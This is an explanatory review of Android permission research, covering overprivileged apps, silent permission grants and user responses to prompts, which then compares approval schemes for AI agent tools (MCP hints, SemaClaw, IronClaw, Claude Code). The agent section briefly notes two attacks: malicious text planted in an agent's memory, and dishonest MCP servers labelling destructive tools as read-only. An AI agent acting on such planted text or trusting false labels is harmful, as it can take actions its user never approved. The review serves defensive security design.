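There is a good case for dividing INTERNET, because most apps hold it and they use it for very different purposes. Google separated local network access from it 16 years later. Merging rare permissions is riskier, because a rare permission can still be harmful. For example, if Google merged the two shortcut permissions, every app that wanted to add a shortcut would get a combination that Kirin's rules forbid.

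*The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) examined 956 Android apps and 1,000 Chrome extensions. The average Android app requested fewer than 4 of the 56 dangerous permissions available at the time. A typical desktop program had the equivalent of all 56, so an attacker who took over an Android app usually gained much less access than one who took over a desktop program. But almost every Android app requested at least one dangerous permission, so users saw a warning almost every time they installed an app.

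The 2009 review had cautioned that warnings do less to distinguish malicious apps when most harmless apps carry them too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and the warning appears on all 10 and on 900 of the 990 harmless ones. An app with the warning then has a 10 in 910, or 1.1 percent, chance of being malicious, compared with 1 percent for an app picked at random.

These figures describe an older version of Android. INTERNET was still classified as a dangerous permission in 2011, and it probably accounted for many of the warnings because most apps requested it. Pew Research Center (2015) found that by mid-2014, shortly before Android introduced runtime prompts, the average app required five permissions, counting all protection levels.

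### Permissions that apps request but do not use

Measuring unnecessary requests is harder than counting requests, because researchers also have to know which permissions an app's code needs. When Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in *Android Permissions Demystified*, Android's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 functions. The team modified a copy of Android 2.2 to record every permission check, ran automatically generated tests on its functions, and found 1,259 that required a permission.

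Their tool, Stowaway, finds the Android functions that an app's code calls and compares the permissions those functions need with the ones requested in the app's manifest. It reported unnecessary permissions in 323 of 900 apps, or 36 percent. The researchers also checked its results by hand on another 40 apps and found that three of its 42 reports of unnecessary permissions were wrong.

In 105 of the 900 apps, Stowaway could not fully trace calls for which the app chooses the function only while it is running. About 30 percent of the remaining 795 apps requested more permissions than they needed, after a correction for false alarms.

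Of these apps, 56 percent had one unnecessary permission, and 94 percent had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers generally tried to request the right permissions but were confused about which ones they needed. For example, 81 percent of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily used the phone's own camera app to take the picture. Other apps contained code copied from forums with incorrect advice. Nine percent of the apps with unnecessary permissions requested some that Android reserves for the system, and those requests had no effect.

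Some developers may also have had a reason to request more permissions than their apps needed. At that time, an update that added permissions prompted the user instead of installing automatically, so a developer could avoid the interruption by requesting them all in the first release.

The finding that about a third of apps requested more permissions than they needed comes from apps downloaded in October 2010, and repeating the measurement today would be difficult. Solanki and colleagues report that few studies have examined which permissions Android's functions require, and that the existing ones are limited or obsolete.

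### How often updates add permissions to an allowed group

Android 6 introduced automatic grants within permission groups, which removed much of the reason to request permissions early. In *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) demonstrated how an update could exploit these grants by modifying an open-source app that reminds users of their contacts' birthdays. Their update added GET_ACCOUNTS, which is in the same group as READ_CONTACTS, and sent a list of the phone's accounts to their server.

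The researchers then looked for the same pattern in two sets of real apps. One came from ApkPure, an app store that Google does not run, and left out games because of their size. The other came from AndroZoo, a research archive, and contained apps from Google's store. To save time, the researchers downloaded only the first 100 kilobytes of each file, which usually include the manifest. About 12 percent of the files could not be read this way, which left 2,865,553 releases. The researchers then excluded about 346,000 releases that targeted versions of Android before runtime prompts.

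Calciati and colleagues compared each release with the closest earlier one in their collection. If a release requested a new permission and the earlier release had requested another from the same group, they counted the new permission as automatically granted.

| | ApkPure | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 13,109 | 794,795 |
| Average number of releases collected per app | About 17 | About 4 |
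| Apps with at least one automatic grant | 2,135 (about 17%) | 55,442 (about 7%) |
| Releases with at least one automatic grant | 2,834 (about 1.6%) | 63,970 (about 2.7%) |

A larger share of apps gained permissions in the ApkPure set than in the AndroZoo set, but a smaller share of releases added them. The ApkPure set had about four times as many releases per app, so each app had more chances to gain a permission. The AndroZoo archive may also be missing releases, in which case one comparison can cover several updates.

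The figures of 17 and 7 percent are too high as measures of new access. In AndroZoo, 39,737 apps requested permission to read shared files when they already had permission to change them, which includes reading. Another 3,748 requested approximate location when they already had precise location. Calciati and colleagues left out these redundant requests when they broke the gains down by permission. Their breakdown for AndroZoo totals about 23,600 gains, far fewer than the 55,442 apps in the headline figure, so that figure must include the redundant requests.

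A rough correction using the published numbers puts the share of apps that gained new access at about 1.5 to 3 percent in AndroZoo and about 4 to 12 percent in ApkPure. The lower figures assume that every app with a redundant request gained nothing else, and the upper figures assume that every gain in the breakdown belonged to a different app. Even the lower figures amount to at least 12,000 apps across the two sets.

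Adding up the breakdown by group gives the following numbers of gains:

| Group | ApkPure | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, including the call log | 704 | 9,493 |
| Contacts | 284 | 5,520 |
| Storage | 218 | 3,789 |
| SMS | 189 | 1,956 |
| Location | 148 | 2,817 |
| Calendar | 10 | 70 |

The phone group accounts for 40 to 45 percent of the gains. It was the largest group in Android 6 and included the call log, which Android 9 moved to its own group. Every gain in the location group gave precise location to an app that had requested only approximate location. In the storage group, apps that could read shared files gained the right to change them.

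These are counts of requests in manifests, and the researchers assumed that users had granted everything the earlier release requested. If a user had refused the group, Android would not have granted the new permission automatically, so the method overstates the number of automatic grants on actual phones. It also misses automatic grants to apps that declare a whole group in their first release and request its permissions one at a time, because their manifests never change. The manifests do not show which error is larger.

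### What apps did with the new permissions

Calciati and colleagues next searched the apps' code for functions that needed the newly gained permissions. They counted a permission as used only if they could trace a path to such a function from a part of the app that Android can start, such as a screen or a background service. At least 56 percent of the permissions met this test. The share was higher for some sensitive permissions, including precise location (74 percent) and reading text messages (75 percent).

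The test shows that an app could use a permission, not that it did so on anyone's phone. It can also miss uses, for example in parts of an app written in another programming language. An unused permission can still matter, because a later update can start using it without another prompt.

Calciati and colleagues ran 400 releases by hand and intercepted their internet traffic. At least 12 percent of the apps sent out the user's precise location, which they had obtained through an automatic grant. Among them were a Finnish news app and a currency calculator for Uzbekistan. About 64 percent of the receiving domains appeared to belong to the apps' developers and the rest to third parties, mostly advertising companies. The researchers judged that approximate location would have been enough for all of these apps. The apps disclosed the collection in their privacy policies, but few users are likely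 to check a privacy policy after an update.

One of the clearest cases of abuse was Good Habit, a quiz meant to teach children good manners. Version 1.3, published on 9 August 2016, requested GET_ACCOUNTS. Two days later, version 1.5 also requested READ_CONTACTS. Anyone who had granted the first permission would not have seen a prompt for the second.

When version 1.5 started, it connected to a server and checked whether it had already uploaded the phone's contacts. If not, it read the entire address book in the background and sent it to the server with the IMEI, a number that identifies the phone. Meanwhile, the screen showed a prompt to log in with Facebook. The app's description did not explain why the quiz needed access to contacts. The app is no longer in Google's store.

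Because GET_ACCOUNTS and READ_CONTACTS are in the same group, the app could read the address book without another prompt. A separate prompt for READ_CONTACTS would have given parents another chance to refuse. However, Android names the group when it asks for a permission, so the prompt for GET_ACCOUNTS had already asked for access to contacts. Parents who agreed to that for a children's quiz might have agreed again. The study cannot show how many would have refused a second prompt.

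Call Block, an app for blocking unwanted callers, is a stronger argument against the contacts group. Users had a good reason to let it check callers against their contacts. A later release added GET_ACCOUNTS, collected the Gmail and Hotmail addresses of accounts on the phone, encrypted them and sent them to a server, which users would hardly have expected. The researchers found no feature that needed the addresses, although they thought the developer might have used them to identify customers for purchases.

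The most widely installed app the researchers examined closely was a keyboard with more than 100 million installations. It already had permission to read the phone's state, for example so that it could close when a call came in. Version 5051 added permission to read the call log and contained code to send the user's call history to a server, but that code ran only when the user opened a particular screen that the app's main screen did not lead to. They confirmed that the keyboard could send the call history, but did not determine how many users' histories, if any, it had sent.

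Calciati and colleagues did not investigate who ran the servers that received the data or what those operators did with it. They chose the most suspicious apps for close inspection, so these cases show that developers have abused automatic grants, but not how common the abuse is. Encrypted traffic may have hidden other leaks.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) examines 5,028 apps from Google's store from 2019 to 2023. At least one antivirus program had flagged 563 of them as malicious. The study concludes that malicious apps came to request fewer permissions, perhaps to avoid detection. As evidence, it cites a drop in the number of malicious apps with the precise location permission, from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023. But the number of malicious apps in which the researchers found any permissions also fell, from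 110 to 33, so the share with precise location rose slightly, from 92 to 94 percent.

The study also doesn't reliably count requests, because it searched the apps' code for permission names instead of reading their manifests. Code can mention a permission that the app never requests, for instance in a ready-made component built for many apps. In 2023, the search found UPDATE_DEVICE_STATS, which ordinary apps cannot obtain, in 811 of 918 harmless apps, but INTERNET in only 534. These results probably reflect the components developers used more than the permissions their apps requested.

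Akanji and colleagues provide better evidence that apps have continued to gain permissions silently. They found that 17 percent of the AndroZoo apps with more than one version added permissions in groups that users had already allowed. In their phone tests, Android 16 still granted such permissions silently, which supports this reading of the manifests.

Calciati and colleagues had found about 7 percent in the same archive. Silent gains may have become more common since then. But AndroZoo has also kept collecting releases, and an app with a longer history has more chances to gain a permission, so the percentage could rise even if developers added permissions no more often than before.

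Counts of automatic grants also leave out access that one app gets through another. For example, an app that can read contacts might let other apps use that function if they hold a permission it has defined. If the developer leaves that permission at the default normal level, any app can get it without a prompt, and Akanji and colleagues point out that the settings do not show it. A count by protection level would show an app with that permission as having only a low-risk permission, even though it could obtain the user's contacts through the first app.

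## Surveys and experiments with phone users

Some researchers study how people respond to permissions by asking them what they fear or what they would do. Others watch people install apps or record their answers to real prompts. The two methods lead to quite different conclusions about how much permissions matter to users.

### Attention in surveys and in practice

In early 2015, 60 percent of app users told Pew Research Center that they had decided against downloading an app after discovering how much personal information it required. In an online survey for *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, 57 percent of 307 Android users said they had rejected an app because of its permissions.

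People tend to overstate their concern about security, so the researchers also interviewed 25 Android users in a coffee shop. They asked for details from anyone who claimed to have rejected an app, and only five people could give any. One of the five could not correctly explain any of the permissions of an app on their own phone.

The researchers also asked participants to find and install an app for shopping coupons, without mentioning security. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Of 24 participants, four looked at the list, ten ignored it but knew it existed, and ten had never noticed it. In the online survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at permissions during their last installation, which is close to four in 24. People may report one recent act more accurately than whether they have ever done something. But with 24 participants,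 the true share of users who look at permissions could be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent.

Three of the ten who ignored the list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. One woman had gradually lost her concern about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it. These accounts are direct evidence of the fatigue predicted in the 2009 review of Android's security. The evidence is limited because it consists of a few people's recollections and concerns a list shown at installation, not the prompts that replaced it.

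Few users later withdraw permissions they granted hastily. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the permission settings of 4,636 Android users, collected in 2018 through an app that displays them. Of these users, 62 percent had at least one app built for a version before Android 6, which receives all its permissions at installation. Only one of those users had withdrawn any of these permissions, although 80 percent of Android users in a separate survey knew that they could. The 4,636 users had all installed a tool for checking permissions, so they may be more cautious or more confused than most.

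### Whether the dangerous level matches what people fear

Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be if an app did various things without their approval. The survey covered 99 risks arising from 54 abilities an app might have. The researchers used the answers to rank the risks, then asked 41 other users to discuss them in their own words. People found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones.

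This broadly supports having more than one level, because people consider some kinds of misuse more serious than others. But the survey covered almost twice as many risks as abilities, and Android gives each permission only one base type. An app that can change contacts might add a duplicate entry or erase the whole address book. Someone rating risks can rate these two separately, but a designer rating the permission has to base the rating on one of them, presumably the worst.

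The ranking also measures only how upset people expect to be, and respondents give up nothing by calling a risk unacceptable. It does not measure frequency, and a terrible risk can be very rare while a mild one is constant. Felt, Egelman and Wagner therefore asked about experiences with misbehaving apps to estimate how often each problem occurred.

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes a proposal that departs more clearly from Android's levels. Its designers concluded that Android could grant most permissions automatically and should prompt for only 12. Several of the 12 are now dangerous permissions, such as those for location, text messages and the call log. But the list also includes ACCESS_WIFI_STATE, NFC and the use of INTERNET while roaming, all covered by normal permissions on current phones.

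The Wi-Fi permission is on the list because the names of nearby networks can reveal roughly where a phone is, even though the permission sounds harmless. Wijesekera and colleagues logged what apps did on people's phones and found that a third of all requests for location information were made through this permission. Google later required the location permission for managing Wi-Fi connections, which suggests that it had also recognized the problem.

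Felt and colleagues thought Android also warned users about too many permissions. They recommended hiding more of them, and gave connecting to a Bluetooth device as an example of something unlikely to cause harm. Google later stopped classifying Bluetooth as dangerous and then partly reversed that decision, so even specialists' estimates of harm have changed.

Refusals on real phones provide another comparison. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and territories through online advertisements. For 30 days, an app on each person's own phone recorded how they answered permission prompts and sometimes asked them why. The participants made 36,152 decisions and refused 16.7 percent of the requests. The rates differed considerably among groups at the same protection level:

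| Permission group | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Microphone | 30% |
| Calendar | 25% |
| Contacts | 19% |
| Location | 15% |
| Storage | 12% |

This table does not rank permissions by harm. People refused access to the calendar more often than access to their location, though a record of someone's movements is hardly less revealing than a list of appointments. Their most common reasons were that they could grant the permission later (27 percent of refusals), did not use the feature that needed it (25 percent), or thought the app shouldn't need it (23 percent). The last two reasons concern how well the request fits the app, and few apps have as obvious a use for a calendar as a map app has for location.

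### What a group's name tells people

When Felt and colleagues ran their study, the installation page showed a category in large type and the specific permission in small type below. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of 83 people who saw it in the online survey, 30 recognized that an app could place calls, and 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

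Participants in the interviews also described a permission too broadly 29 percent of the time, and the researchers traced all but three of these mistakes to the category heading. One person who saw the heading for personal information thought it covered passwords. Only nine of 25 participants correctly said whether an app they used could send text messages, which is no better than guessing. Many assumed that some other permission on the list included texting, because they didn't know that Android had a separate permission for it.

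Runtime prompts no longer include the small type, so users see only a short sentence about the group. Shen and colleagues tested these sentences on 359 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, about half of them Android users and half iPhone users. Each person saw prompts for four randomly chosen groups and ticked the actions they thought each would allow. Only 22 people, or 6.1 percent, got all four right.

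That figure makes the prompts look worse than they are, because a person on a phone has to understand one prompt at a time. The average for a single Android group was about 38 percent, with large differences between groups:

| Group | What the Android prompt asked to do | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Access the device's location | 80.5% |
| SMS | Send and view SMS messages | 64.9% |
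| Camera | Take pictures and record videos | 55.7% |
| Calendar | Access the calendar | 48.6% |
| Storage | Access photos, media and files | 16.7% |
| Phone | Make and manage phone calls | 10.3% |
| Contacts | Access contacts | 8.3% |
| Call log | Access the phone's call logs | 8.3% |

Ninety percent of participants knew that the prompt for the contacts group covered reading contacts, but only 33 percent knew that it covered saving new ones, and only 24 percent knew that it covered the email address of their Google account. Most people who answer Courier's prompt would therefore not expect the app to add contacts later. This weakens the argument that one answer can count as consent to everything in the group.

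Shen and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to misunderstand groups that contain more permissions. They report a strong negative correlation (−0.885) between a group's size and the share of correct answers. But the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.114), and it can be reproduced from just four averages: 68, 41, 13 and 10 percent correct for groups of one, two, three and five permissions.

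The group sizes also match the number of correct boxes in the test, not the number of permissions in each Android group. SMS counts as two, although Google's code put six permissions in that group. A question with more correct boxes is harder to get entirely right, even if people understand each action equally well. If someone has a 60 percent chance of recognizing each action, independently of the others, they have a 60 percent chance of getting a question with one correct box right, but only a 22 percent chance (0.6³) with three. Felt and colleagues had noticed the same effect in their own quiz and compared only questions with the same number of correct answers.

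The wording of a permission prompt, as well as the size of the permission group, may affect how well people understand it. The questions about SMS and the call log each had two correct boxes, but 65 percent of people answered correctly for SMS and 8 percent for the call log. The SMS prompt named both actions, sending and viewing, while the call log prompt mentioned only "access". People also confused the call log with related groups, and 38.5 percent thought call log permission let an app read their contacts.

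Smaller groups can also confuse users. Forty-one percent of Android users thought the camera prompt would let an app read stored pictures and videos, which Google had placed in the separate storage group. Because of this misconception, users get no benefit from the separation when they answer the prompt, and may refuse a harmless request.

People who understood a permission group tended to be slightly more cautious about granting it. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people about three invented apps. When an energy company's app requested their location, 74 percent of Android users who correctly understood the prompt allowed the request, compared with 83 percent of those who did not. The difference was similar for a ride-sharing app that requested calendar access. For contacts, the difference was reversed and not statistically significant, partly because so few people understood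 that group.

### What better explanations change

The second survey also tested whether extra information in a prompt would change participants' answers. They answered an ordinary prompt, then answered it again with a message added. The messages concerned background access, transmission of the data, the app's rating, its reviews, the share of other users who had agreed, or the company's privacy certificates. Each person saw either favourable or unfavourable messages about one of these subjects.

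Unfavourable messages usually had a larger effect than favourable ones. Of the Android users who had allowed a restaurant app to access their contacts, 46 percent changed their answer when they learned that it would do so while they were not using it. Of those who had refused, 8 percent changed their answer when they were told that it would not. People rated information about background access as the most helpful and the share of other users who had agreed as the least helpful.

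Only about 50 people on each system saw each version, so the percentages come from small groups. The apps were invented, no real data was at risk, and asking the same question twice may have encouraged people to reconsider. The experiment measured whether people changed their answers and how helpful they found the messages, so it does not show that the messages helped them understand what a group contains.

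Cao and colleagues observed that, in daily use, people refused 7.1 percent of permission requests when the app had first displayed its own explanation, compared with 15.4 percent of other requests. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because developers who explain their requests may also make better apps or ask at better moments. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) studied both the timing of prompts and the reasons given for them in *Explanation Beats Context*, and found that the reasons mattered more.

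A developer's reason for requesting a permission can be convincing but false. On iPhones, the developer's explanation appears inside the system's own dialog, and 55 percent of the iPhone users Shen and colleagues surveyed did not know that the developer had written it. People who think the text comes from Apple may believe a dishonest developer's explanation because they trust the company.

People seem to learn from the conditions on a grant without much text. In the same survey, 83 percent of iPhone users understood that an app could read their location in the background if they chose "Always allow". In a 2013 study, only 17 percent of people knew that background apps could have the same abilities as visible ones. The dialog then had no option to allow access only while the app was in use. The studies used different questions and participants, so the new option probably explains only part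 of the improvement.

### Which accesses people would block

Prompts cover only the first request, but an app may use a permission thousands of times afterwards. Wijesekera and colleagues wanted to know whether people would approve of those later uses. They modified Android 4.1 to record every use of a permission and gave phones running this version to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week.

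The study was based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the situation. For example, people who give a weather app their location expect a local forecast, but they may object if the app also collects their location at night while the phone is on a bedside table.

The phones recorded 27 million requests, and 75 percent of them came when the participant had no sign that the app was running. The software also sometimes took a screenshot when an app used one of the 12 permissions on the list. At the end of the week, participants looked at 423 of these screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it.

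The 36 participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35 percent, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. In 79 cases they thought the app didn't need the access. One participant wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." In 49 cases they considered the data too private. They would have blocked 29 percent of the requests made while the app was visible and 43 percent of those made while it was hidden.

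Wijesekera and colleagues then built statistical models to see what best predicted these answers. They compared the models with a score called AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra variables, so a lower score is better. For requests made while the screen was on, the results were:

| Information in the model | AIC |
|---|---|
| App | 546.0 |
| Participant | 490.6 |
| Participant and app | 491.9 |
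| Participant, app, and whether the app was visible | 481.7 |
| Participant, app, visibility, and type of permission | 484.2 |

Knowing who was answering improved the prediction far more than knowing the app. Visibility improved it further, but the type of permission did not improve it enough to justify the extra variables. When the screen was off, the type of permission helped slightly by this score, but not by a second score that penalizes extra variables more heavily.

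This is the best evidence that context can explain decisions better than the permission does, but the study asked only about permissions that researchers had already decided deserved a prompt. If participants had also judged the permission to vibrate the phone, the type of permission would probably have predicted their answers quite well. The result is therefore weak evidence against separating normal from dangerous permissions. It does suggest that ranking the dangerous ones more finely by type would miss much of what people care about.

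The study also had only 36 participants, and they judged the requests afterwards, when blocking a request could not break an app they needed. The researchers chose the requests to cover many combinations of app and permission, so the 35 percent is not an estimate for all requests on a phone.

A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), explored the idea that a phone should ask again only when the circumstances have changed. If someone is comfortable sharing her location with an app she is looking at, the phone should not ask again in the same situation, but it should treat a request from the background differently. In a field study with 131 people, the researchers built a program that learned from each person's earlier answers and correctly predicted 96.8 percent of their decisions.

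### What predicts a refusal in daily use

Cao and colleagues tested how context affects real decisions. After some permission prompts, their app asked people whether they had expected the request. People refused 12.2 percent of the requests they had expected and 26.9 percent of those they had not. The gap appeared in every permission group the researchers compared.

Their largest statistical model considered a dozen factors together, along with differences between individual people and apps. Its coefficients translate into the following changes in the odds of a refusal, meaning the number of refusals for each grant:

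| Comparison | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Unexpected request rather than expected | 3.4 |
| Microphone rather than location | 1.8 |
| Contacts rather than location | 1.3 |
| Storage rather than location | 0.7 |
| Explanation from the app rather than none | 0.5 |

Whether users expected a request affected the odds of refusal more than any change of permission group did. Changing the group from storage to microphone, for example, multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Apps and people also varied widely. The odds were about four times as high for an app one standard deviation more likely than average to be refused, and likewise for a person one standard deviation more likely than average to refuse. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) notes in its account of earlier research that users decide mainly by how a request relates to the app's function and to their own expectations.

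The two findings agree even though they come from very different studies, but both rely on people's own reports of what they expected. Cao and colleagues asked about expectation just after participants had decided on a request, when those who had refused may have been more likely to call it unexpected. Their participants had also clicked on an advertisement and agreed to install an app that monitored them, which the most cautious people would not do. Another 2,207 people joined the study but left before its 30 days were over.

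The study treats each permission group as one permission, so it can't show whether someone would have answered a request to read contacts differently from a request to change them. It also records no decision when Android grants a later request without asking the user.

### Scarce attention and finer distinctions

The argument for coarse groups is that apps request data too often for users to answer a prompt each time. On the phones that Wijesekera and colleagues studied, apps obtained location, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times per person per day. Asking once per group leaves users with far fewer decisions. In the study by Cao and colleagues, participants made about 21 decisions in 30 days, even though they installed 42 apps on average.

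Felt and colleagues also favoured keeping categories, despite the confusion the headings caused, because eight permissions in three categories produce only three warnings. They advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until users understood them better. That seemed unlikely from their interviews, in which even the participants who understood the most made mistakes. They saw more promise in a minority of expert users, who could warn others in reviews. Twenty-two of their 25 participants read reviews while choosing an app, far more than looked at permissions.

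Twenty-one decisions a month is a bearable load, so phones could probably ask somewhat more often. Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues seldom said that they had answered just to dismiss the prompt. Most of the reasons they gave involved weighing the app's usefulness against privacy. This suggests that current prompts have not fatigued every user, though it doesn't rule out fatigue, because people may give a sensible reason for an answer they tapped by habit.

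People also use more specific options when a phone offers them. Two thirds of the Android 10 participants who allowed location access limited it to when they were using the app. Participants said they would have preferred a temporary grant for 24 percent of the requests they accepted. Google's one-time permissions in Android 11 met part of this demand. These options divide a permission by when the app can use it, and they add a button to an existing prompt instead of adding another prompt.

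Deciding by context could take up less of the user's attention and still respect such distinctions, because the phone can handle familiar situations itself, but it sometimes guesses wrong. A program that is right 96.8 percent of the time would make around 160 mistakes a day if it made about 5,100 access decisions. A wrong refusal might break a feature without the user knowing why. She might never notice a wrong grant, whereas a prompt would give her a chance to object.

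None of these studies changed only how permissions were grouped. Shen and colleagues compared permission groups that also differed in wording and subject, and neither field study compared people with coarser groups to people with finer ones. A direct test would give two sets of people the same apps, showing one set a single prompt for contacts and the other separate prompts for reading and changing them. The apps would make some requests without good reason, and the researchers would count how many of these each set refused. The test would have to run long enough for habits to form. In the phone-app example, separate prompts would lose their advantage if attention fell by half. Without such a test, it is unknown whether attention falls by more or less than that.

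## How AI agent systems sort their tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Designers of agents have to decide which actions need a person's approval, and users of agents have no more attention to spare than phone users do. Designers' schemes range from two broad tiers to rules for single commands.

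### Agents, tools and tool calls

A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends an email. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool with particular inputs, called arguments, such as an email's recipient and text.

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to deal with her inbox. The runtime, which is the software around the model, sends the model her request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to read the newest message. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. Because every call passes through the runtime, it can check each one before executing it, much as Android's location service checks whether an app holds the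 location permission.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other systems. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The agent's software, the client, reads this list and sends calls to the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an agent that never asks anyone for approval can still comply. The specification leaves the design of any prompts to the client.

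### Two tiers and four capabilities

SemaClaw, an open-source personal agent from a research group at the appliance maker Midea, has one of the coarsest schemes. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's tools into internal and external ones. Internal tools, such as those that search the agent's memory or pass tasks between agents, come with the system and run without the user's approval. External tools include file operations, requests to outside services and anything from an MCP server that the user has installed. Before each external call, the agent pauses and shows the user the tool and its arguments, and the user can approve, refuse or change the call.

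Zhu and colleagues exempt internal tools because they "cannot affect systems outside" the agent. Their list of exempt tools includes one for delivering outbound messages, which may only mean replies in the user's own chat, but the example shows how much the exemption depends on what the designer counts as outside the agent. Memory may also be risky, since Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious text stored there can influence what an agent does later.

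The external tier also mixes actions with very different risks. Checking a weather forecast and deleting a folder both require a prompt every time, so the prompt doesn't help the user tell which one deserves more thought. The 2009 review of Android's security had warned about this problem.

IronClaw, an agent whose developers made security a main goal, has four permissions, which cover actions such as reading files in the agent's workspace and calling other tools. Unlike SemaClaw's prompts, these permissions limit what a tool can do while it runs in a sandbox, so they are closer to an Android app's permissions. But IronClaw sandboxes only the tools it calls directly, not those it reaches through an MCP server. Pirch and colleagues call the scheme coarse and report that finer permissions are still uncommon in agents of this type.

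### Tools that arrive with their own labels

MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations or hints, to each tool. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe them as a basic vocabulary of risk:

| Hint | What "yes" means | Assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
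| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

Android treats a permission without a protection level as normal, but an MCP client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach external systems. Many servers provide no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

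Google rates the permissions that Android defines, but an MCP server's author labels their own tools, so a dishonest author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The maintainers left each client to decide, and most now trust a server because the user chose to install it.

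Even accurate labels may not protect the user if the client checks only one of them. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a server could truthfully mark the mail assistant's sending tool as non-destructive. If the client asks the user for approval only before running destructive tools, the assistant can email anyone without approval. The client should instead ask before running any tool that both changes something and deals with outside parties. The assistant would then need approval to send mail but not to read it.

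Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March 2026. The maintainers suggest asking how each one would change what a client does. This is a good test for any set of tiers, because a tier that doesn't change the procedure only gives people more to learn. The Model Context Protocol group working on the labels still lists the choice between a few clear hints and a richer vocabulary as an open question.

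### Fifteen permissions for office work

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) presents a finer scheme, with 15 permissions in three risk tiers. It is designed for companies whose agents work with code, customer records, databases and email. By default, an agent doesn't get first-tier permissions, such as proposing a change to the company's code. It needs a justification for second-tier permissions, such as exporting a file, and normally gets third-tier permissions, such as reading an uploaded file.

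Noyan rejected a single permission called internal_search. Each permission had to match one credential, such as an access token, that the company could issue or withhold, and no single credential would cover a search of all its internal systems. Noyan also separated reading from writing where their risks differ, since reading can leak data and writing can let an attacker impersonate someone or leave something behind.

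This is a good argument for keeping permissions fine-grained, but it has little bearing on prompts. Android also stores separate permissions underneath its groups, and it groups them to spare users' attention. In Noyan's design, no user answers a prompt. A program compares the request with the maximum for the employee's department, a second model predicts which permissions the task needs, and a final filter removes forbidden combinations. The second model needs higher confidence to grant a riskier permission.

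Noyan has not yet tested whether the whole design stops attacks. The published test covers the data for training the second model. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees of an invented company might make, and a separate step labelled each with the permissions it needed. One human reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers.

Noyan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

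κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most tasks need only two to four of the 15 permissions, so two reviewers who refuse nearly everything would agree most of the time. Kappa was 0.917 over 688 decisions, and rose to 0.967 after the reviewer rechecked the disagreements and attributed half of them to human error. The second figure is less independent because the same person made the original labels and judged the disputes.

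The model also rated each task's data as low, medium or high in sensitivity, but it disagreed with the reviewer on 24 of the 60 tasks. Noyan found these ratings too subjective to use. The model and the reviewer disagreed about at least one permission on 20 tasks, but each task involved about 11 permission decisions and only one sensitivity rating. It was therefore much easier to agree on which tools a task needed than on how sensitive its data was.

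The first set of requests included 46 cases in which a task needed a permission that the department was not allowed to have. After Noyan revised the rules, there were three. Some of this drop came from loosening the limits. Three departments gained permission to read email, for instance, and finance gained access to the company's issue tracker. The exercise showed that the original limits would have blocked ordinary work, but it did not show that the revised limits were safer.

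### Claude Code's rules for single commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read and edit files and run commands in a shell, the program through which a computer accepts typed commands. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sorts its tools into three tiers:

| Type of tool | Asks first? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Not applicable |
| Shell commands | Yes | Permanently, for that command in that project |
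| File changes | Yes | Until the session ends |

A shell approval lasts longer than one for editing files, even though a shell can do more damage. This can be reasonable because a saved shell approval covers a named command or pattern, such as running the project's tests, while an approval for editing files is broader.

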